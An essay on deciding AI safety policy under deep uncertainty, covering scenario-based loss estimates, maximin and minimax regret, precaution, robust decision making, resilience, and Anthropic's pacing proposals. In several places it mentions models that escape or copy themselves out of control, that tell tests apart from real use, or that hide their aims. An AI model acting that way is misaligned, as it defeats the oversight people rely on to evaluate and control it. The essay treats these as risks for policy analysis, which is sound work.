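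The programme is a good precedent for estimating damage but a poor one for estimating probability. It asked insurers what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that was. An insurer can look up the buildings it covers in Atlanta, but it has no comparable records for estimating how often terrorists will build radioactive bombs.

Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They model losses as a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Disasters of each kind occur at random, on average λ times a year, and each causes a random loss averaging ξ. The expected annual loss from each kind is λ × ξ, and the agency adds up these expected losses for all the observed and imagined kinds.

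Suppose an insurer's records show two AI incidents a year that cost $5 million each, so it expects to lose $10 million a year. Scenario writers then describe an AI-assisted attack on payment systems that would cost $50 billion. If the underwriters put the chance of the attack at 0.2 per cent a year, it adds $100 million to the expected annual loss.

| Annual chance of the imagined attack | Expected annual loss ($ million) |
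|---|---|
| Not considered | 10 |
| 0.02% | 20 |
| 0.2% | 110 |
| 2% | 1,010 |

The insurer's records now account for less than a tenth of the $110 million estimate. If the underwriters' probability is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the correct total could be anywhere from $20 million to about $1 billion. The underwriters will not soon be able to correct their estimate from experience, because at 0.2 per cent a year they would most likely see no such attack for centuries. The spread of possible losses changes even more than the average. The standard deviation of the annual total rises from about $7 million to more than $2 billion, so an insurer that collected exactly the expected loss in premiums each year would be ruined if the attack came early.

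Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst underestimates losses by not speculating in this organised way. If the analyst had a one in four chance of thinking of the payment attack anyway, their estimate would on average include only $25 million of the $100 million, and so be $75 million below the underwriters' figure. The calculation treats this gap as the analyst's error because it assumes that the underwriters are right on average about the size of losses, and that their mistakes only make the estimate less precise. Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check".

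The paper also considers underwriters who are too anxious. A regulator that delays any AI system with an expected annual loss above $500 million would allow the system in the example if the underwriters put the chance of the attack at 0.2 per cent, and delay it if they said 2 per cent. Carpenter and colleagues think that keeping the two groups separate helps, because underwriters who did not write a frightening story are freer to call it very unlikely. This should protect the estimate from a storyteller's enthusiasm, but not from a mistake that both groups share, such as the expectation of slow AI progress that most forecasters held until recently.

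The details in a story help underwriters estimate the damage, but each one makes the story less likely. The chance of a bomb on one corner at one moment is close to zero, even if the chance of a similar bomb in some American city is not. If underwriters price the exact story, the danger will look negligible. If they price every attack of the same general kind, two stories may overlap, and the agency may count the same danger twice. To avoid this, the agency would have to define categories that do not overlap before adding up the estimates, which is difficult for disasters that nobody has seen.

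Some of the benefits remain even if the probability estimate is wrong. In another of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Readers can look for points where someone could have stopped the attack. For example, an AI company might have noticed the request for help, or officials might have checked which laboratories held the necessary materials. These measures could be worth taking whether the annual chance of the attack is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

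The method leaves out anything that nobody has imagined. If a second $50 billion disaster is as likely as the payment attack but no storyteller has thought of it, the agency will publish an expected loss of $110 million when the right figure is $210 million. Each new story identifies one more disaster, but nobody knows how many remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues recommend continuing as long as the expected benefit of another story exceeds its cost. That benefit depends on which disaster somebody thinks of next, so the agency has to guess when to stop. New AI abilities may also make new disasters possible faster than the storytellers can describe them.

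Carpenter and colleagues warn that trying to list the possible disasters could make people overconfident. An analyst who has spent years on the list may underestimate what is still missing from it, where someone who had never tried to make one might assume that many disasters were missing.

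## AI safety plans that do not depend on agreed probabilities

People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still agree on what to do about it. Suppose a developer has a new AI model that may have a hidden danger. The developer can release it to everyone, release it in stages starting with a few vetted customers, or halt the project. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better. A policy's regret is the gap between its score and the best score any policy would get in the same situation.

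| Policy | Model is harmless | Model hides a danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1000 | 940 |
| Staged release | 80 | −100 | 40 |
| Halt | −50 | −60 | 150 |

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the policy whose worst possible score is highest. That policy is halting, which can score no lower than −60. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, maximin uses no probabilities.

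Leonard Savage suggested another rule without probabilities, minimax regret, under which the developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Halting a harmless model gives up 150 points, and fully releasing a dangerous one gives up 940. Staged release gives up at most 40, so the developer chooses it.

A developer who maximises expected value needs only a rough estimate of the probability of danger, *p*. Full release is worth 100 − 1100*p*, staged release 80 − 180*p*, and halting −50 − 10*p*. Full release is therefore best if *p* is below about 2 per cent, staged release if it is between about 2 and 76 per cent, and halting if it is higher. Someone who estimates *p* at 3 per cent and someone who estimates it at 30 per cent should both choose staged release, even if neither can show that the other is wrong.

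This wide agreement depends on staged release containing most of the damage. If staged release halved the damage instead, to −500, it would be the best option only at probabilities between about 4 and 23 per cent.

Minimax regret also has the odd feature that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the choice between two others. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme of defences that would score 200 if the danger is real and −500 if it is not. The largest regret is now 600 for the crash programme, 300 for staged release and 260 for halting, so the developer halts instead of releasing in stages.

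### Adding what the list left out

Now suppose the developer has overlooked two possibilities. The model might copy itself from any computer outside the laboratory, which would make a small release as harmful as a large one. Or attackers might already have a similar model, in which case hospitals and banks would need this one to find their security flaws before the attackers do.

| Policy | Model escapes from any release | Attackers have a similar model |
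|---|---|---|
| Full release | −1000 | 100 |
| Staged release | −1000 | 50 |
| Halt | −60 | −1000 |

The choice under each rule depends on which of these the developer thinks of.

| Possibilities on the list | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| The original two | Halt | Staged release |
| With escape added | Halt | Halt |
| With attackers added | Staged release | Staged release |
| All four | All three tie | Full and staged release tie |

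The possibility of escape can also change the choice of someone who uses expected value. If they put the probability of the original danger at 10 per cent, they should switch from staged release to halting once they put the probability of escape above about 11 per cent. But they can give a far-fetched possibility little weight, whereas under maximin and minimax regret it counts as much as a likely one.

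### When to plan for the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines when regulators should use maximin. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that the rule makes most sense when three conditions all hold: people cannot give probabilities with any confidence, they care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

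The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle for regulators. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they had no idea of the odds, most people would choose B, giving up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the bullet. If they learned that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, and that B almost always brought the slap, they might reasonably choose A. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. This excludes far-fetched disasters, but deciding which threats are realistic takes a rough judgement of probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

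The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about what people would give up by halting it. In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein called such gains "miracles" and noted that they may mirror worst cases, with very high payoffs and low or unknown probabilities. He thinks maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he finds it attractive in some cases, including when probabilities are unavailable or the distribution has a fat tail, provided that avoiding the danger does not mean giving up too much.

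Regulators who lack agreed probabilities can sometimes use breakeven analysis. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worth having because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. The method fails if a technology might cause anywhere from zero to $900 billion in harm and its benefits are equally uncertain. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

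### The precautionary principle and its own dangers

In its weak form, which few people reject, the precautionary principle holds that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is not a reason to refuse to regulate (Sunstein 2002, *The Paralyzing Principle*). The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement on the environment, is an example. In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe.

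Sunstein calls the strong form of the precautionary principle paralysing because regulation can be dangerous too. A government that bans a new medicine may prevent side effects but let patients die of the disease. A regulator who halts the model in the example protects people from its hidden danger, but leaves hospitals and banks exposed if attackers have a similar model. If officials must avoid every choice that could cause a disaster, they can neither allow the model nor stop it.

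This is a good objection to the strong form, but it does not show that the unknown dangers on each side are equal. Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A developer can lift a halt next month but cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, since anyone may have copied them. Precautions that keep a choice open therefore have an advantage even when nobody knows the odds. The advantage is not absolute, because delay can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die waiting for a useful system, and a company that stops for long enough may never regain its lead over a more reckless rival.

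### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which it would fail. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which people agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. They cannot choose a plan this way if they disagree about the forecast, and if they agree on a wrong one, they may be overconfident in a plan that does not work.

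An analyst begins by writing down a plan and what would count as failure. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to vetted customers, look for signs of misuse, and withdraw the model as soon as it finds any. The plan fails if damage from misuse reaches $1 billion.

Next, the analyst lists what is uncertain and gives each item a range instead of a probability. For example, the damage might start at $1 million and grow with a constant doubling time of between one and ten days, and the developer might take between 3 and 30 days to notice. Ten values from each range give 100 possible futures, and the analyst calculates the damage in each.

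The plan fails in 12 cases. In all 12, the damage doubles at least ten times before the developer notices, which multiplies it by 1,024 or more. This pattern is more useful than the number of failures because the developer can learn from it that the plan is safe only if the developer can detect misuse within about ten doublings.

The analyst then revises the plan and tests it again. Letting in half as many customers might halve the starting damage, but this allows only one more doubling and leaves 10 failures. If better monitoring always catches misuse within nine days, the damage never exceeds $512 million and no failures remain. The developer can compare the cost of monitoring with that of other changes, then repeat the process with new futures, such as one in which a customer steals the weights. Withdrawing the model would not stop the thief, so faster detection would help little and the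 developer would need stronger protection for the weights.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose which futures to test. Failing in 12 of 100 futures does not mean a 12 per cent chance of failure, because we don't know that the futures are equally likely. If the analyst also tested doubling times of 11 to 20 days, the plan would fail in 12 of 200 futures and look twice as safe, even though it had not changed. The limit of ten doublings would stay the same, so planners should trust it more than the share of failures. But they would have missed the problem of stolen weights if nobody had thought to include it.

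Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel with changing members would choose the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans for them. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the situation is. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it did not act as promised.

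A panel with changing members would make it harder for companies to choose only easy scenarios, but it would not remove blind spots that the whole field shares. The registry could still help with a danger nobody has named, because people who have agreed who may shut down a data centre and whom to call first can use the same arrangements in an unexpected emergency.

### What waiting costs

Planners who prefer to wait until they know more face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, they may adopt rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The evidence is also slow to arrive. Companies keep much of what they know private, and AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

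The scores in the first table can show what evidence is worth. Suppose a perfect test could tell the developer whether the model has a hidden danger. The developer would then release a harmless model, scoring 100 points, and halt a dangerous one, scoring −60. If *p* is the chance of danger, the average score is 100 − 160*p*, compared with 80 − 180*p* for staged release without the test. The test therefore adds 20 + 20*p*, or about 21 points if the chance of danger is 3 per cent and 26 points if it is 30 per cent. People whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold should value the test almost equally.

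The case for waiting for evidence assumes that nothing bad happens in the meantime. "Wait for evidence" can mean two very different policies, depending on whether the model is available during the wait. A developer who holds the model back during the test loses only time, but if the model is already in public use, people face its full danger until the result arrives.

A clean record can also mislead people. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of nine successes in a row would be about 39 per cent.

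Waiting is most dangerous when preparation takes a long time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if AI progresses extremely fast and systems often hide their aims, governments that wait for clear signs of losing control may not have time to prepare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats a warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise rejects waiting to observe harm before responding when the harm would be severe. It still defers work on some risks because it expects to foresee them and have time to respond. This is reasonable for risks that someone has already identified and is monitoring, but it offers little protection against risks that nobody has thought of.

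Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, as labeling rules require food companies to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They want developers to register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess them, and report serious incidents.

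Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to keep such records would weaken the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded. Critics may say that the paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

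Reporting duties can uncover a danger nobody has identified, as long as companies must report anything serious, not just items on a list. But an incident report comes after the fact, so it cannot prevent an irreversible first failure.

### Early and adaptive regulation

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen want regulators to act before that point. They argue that in a complex system, the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders does most to stop a pandemic at the start, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they know more, it may have spread too far. Kolt and colleagues expect a similar pattern with AI systems that many people adopt quickly and connect to one another.

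One proposal is to change what triggers action. A regulator might tighten safety standards after interim results from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final results or for studies of the exact probability of harm. The regulator would also ask how closely the model connects to other systems and whether a failure could spread through them.

The case for extra safeguards depends on how damage grows. Suppose a fault causes $1 million of damage at first and the total doubles every week. After ten weeks, it exceeds $1 billion. If extra safeguards cost $5 million a week, ten weeks of them cost $50 million, which is worth paying if the chance of such a fault is above about 5 per cent. If the damage instead grew by $1 million each week, it would reach only $11 million, and the safeguards would cost more than they could save.

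Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology, but reply that delay can multiply the damage, while the costs of acting early often only add up. The example supports them for faults that spread, but the costs of acting early can still add up to a large sum. A regulator who spent $50 million on each of 20 warnings, only one of them real, would spend $1 billion, about as much as the fault would have cost. Regulators therefore need some idea of how often their warnings are false, though not an exact probability of disaster.

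The rules would also have to change as regulators learn. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets officials amend some provisions, but does not make clear what they would have to learn before adding a system to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because a law that tried to specify every trigger would miss some. But companies cannot easily predict what an open-ended standard will require. Regulators must also be able to act on a very large number of users at once, which Kolt and colleagues think may require automated oversight, despite its risks, because people could not check everything.

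This approach can help against a danger nobody has identified, because officials can see that thousands of companies depend on one model even if they don't know what will go wrong with it. If the first failure is irreversible, early intervention works only if there is some warning, and changing the rules afterwards won't help, because regulators can learn only from failures that people survive.

### Resilience

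In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt it, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies.

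Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions. To make a biological attack less likely, for example, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. During an outbreak, contact tracing and quarantines limit the damage. Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics speed up recovery. Afterwards, governments can change their systems to be less vulnerable next time.

Planners can prepare for a harmful effect without guessing its cause. A hospital that can keep its patients safe for a week without computers is better prepared for extortion by criminals, a power cut, a faulty software update or an AI system behaving in a way nobody foresaw. Resilience is therefore one of the better protections against dangers nobody has identified, as long as their effects are familiar. Such preparations do not address a gradual loss of political control to AI systems.

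Resilience is also useful because prevention rarely works every time. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attacks has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks. Mengesha argues that because prevention has limits, companies and governments should plan together for its failure. He still thinks prevention deserves priority for dangers that could end humanity, since nobody would be left to recover.

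Critics say Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on slow change. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects scenarios of sudden, explosive progress and describes what the two consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A median is a poor guide when a less likely outcome is much worse. In the first table, full release is best if the model is harmless. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent should expect the model to be harmless, but full release is still worth −10 points on average, compared with 62 for staged release. However, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience because their forecast may be wrong.

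Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among those who hold AI policy to too high a standard of evidence, because the two argue against precautions based on speculative estimates. This criticism is only partly fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty, which is the purpose of Casper and colleagues' own process rules. The two groups disagree more sharply about strong measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic steps to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, since the main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

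AI abilities have so far advanced faster than most forecasters expected, while the effects on national output and employment have remained small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But slow adoption gives only limited protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if hospitals take years to improve their defences. Bengio and colleagues find that current efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and mostly untested.

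When a harmful release is irreversible but survivable, resilience may be the only remaining option. Nobody can recall published weights, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models with public weights are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Hospitals and banks may therefore have only months to prepare before public models gain abilities that a closed model already has.

### Pausing and pacing

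Slowing AI development would give people more time for this work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. They wanted the option to slow down because competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone.

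Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their AI systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants companies to slow down but considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

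In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and Anthropic's security for model weights, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

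Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) reports their results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

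| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
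| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. The six-week delay has little effect on dangerous capabilities because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland suspects the true delay is slightly longer than 2 to 3 days. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

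The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, not how much safer people would be when they did. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to protect its weights, and preventing a theft would make the delay worthwhile even if it hardly changed when those abilities arrive. Outsiders will find the delay's value hard to judge. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

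The measures, however, would gain far less time than Amodei himself considers useful. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, but they estimate that even a 60-day waiting period would gain about four months.

Olle Häggström thinks the approach is too timid. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and had criticised Amodei for proposing to slow to 50 when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The comparison works well for a single developer, but Amodei worries that if Anthropic stopped, less careful developers would continue and still put everyone else at risk.

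Another reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated this worry with numbers. If a careful company has an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have 60 per cent, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. The argument is fair, but it depends on two probabilities that nobody can check, and companies have an obvious motive to think themselves the careful ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks small.

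Lifland would use an international agreement to avoid the problem of stopping alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. His plan would give up more of AI's benefits than Amodei's would, and it depends on governments being able to check that others have stopped.

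A pause that held would postpone all dangers that require more capable AI, including those nobody had identified, before the first irreversible failure. It would not address dangers in models already in use, and delaying pretraining would not stop a company from making its existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. People would also have to use the extra time to look for dangers and prepare for them, because otherwise the pause would only delay the same surprises.
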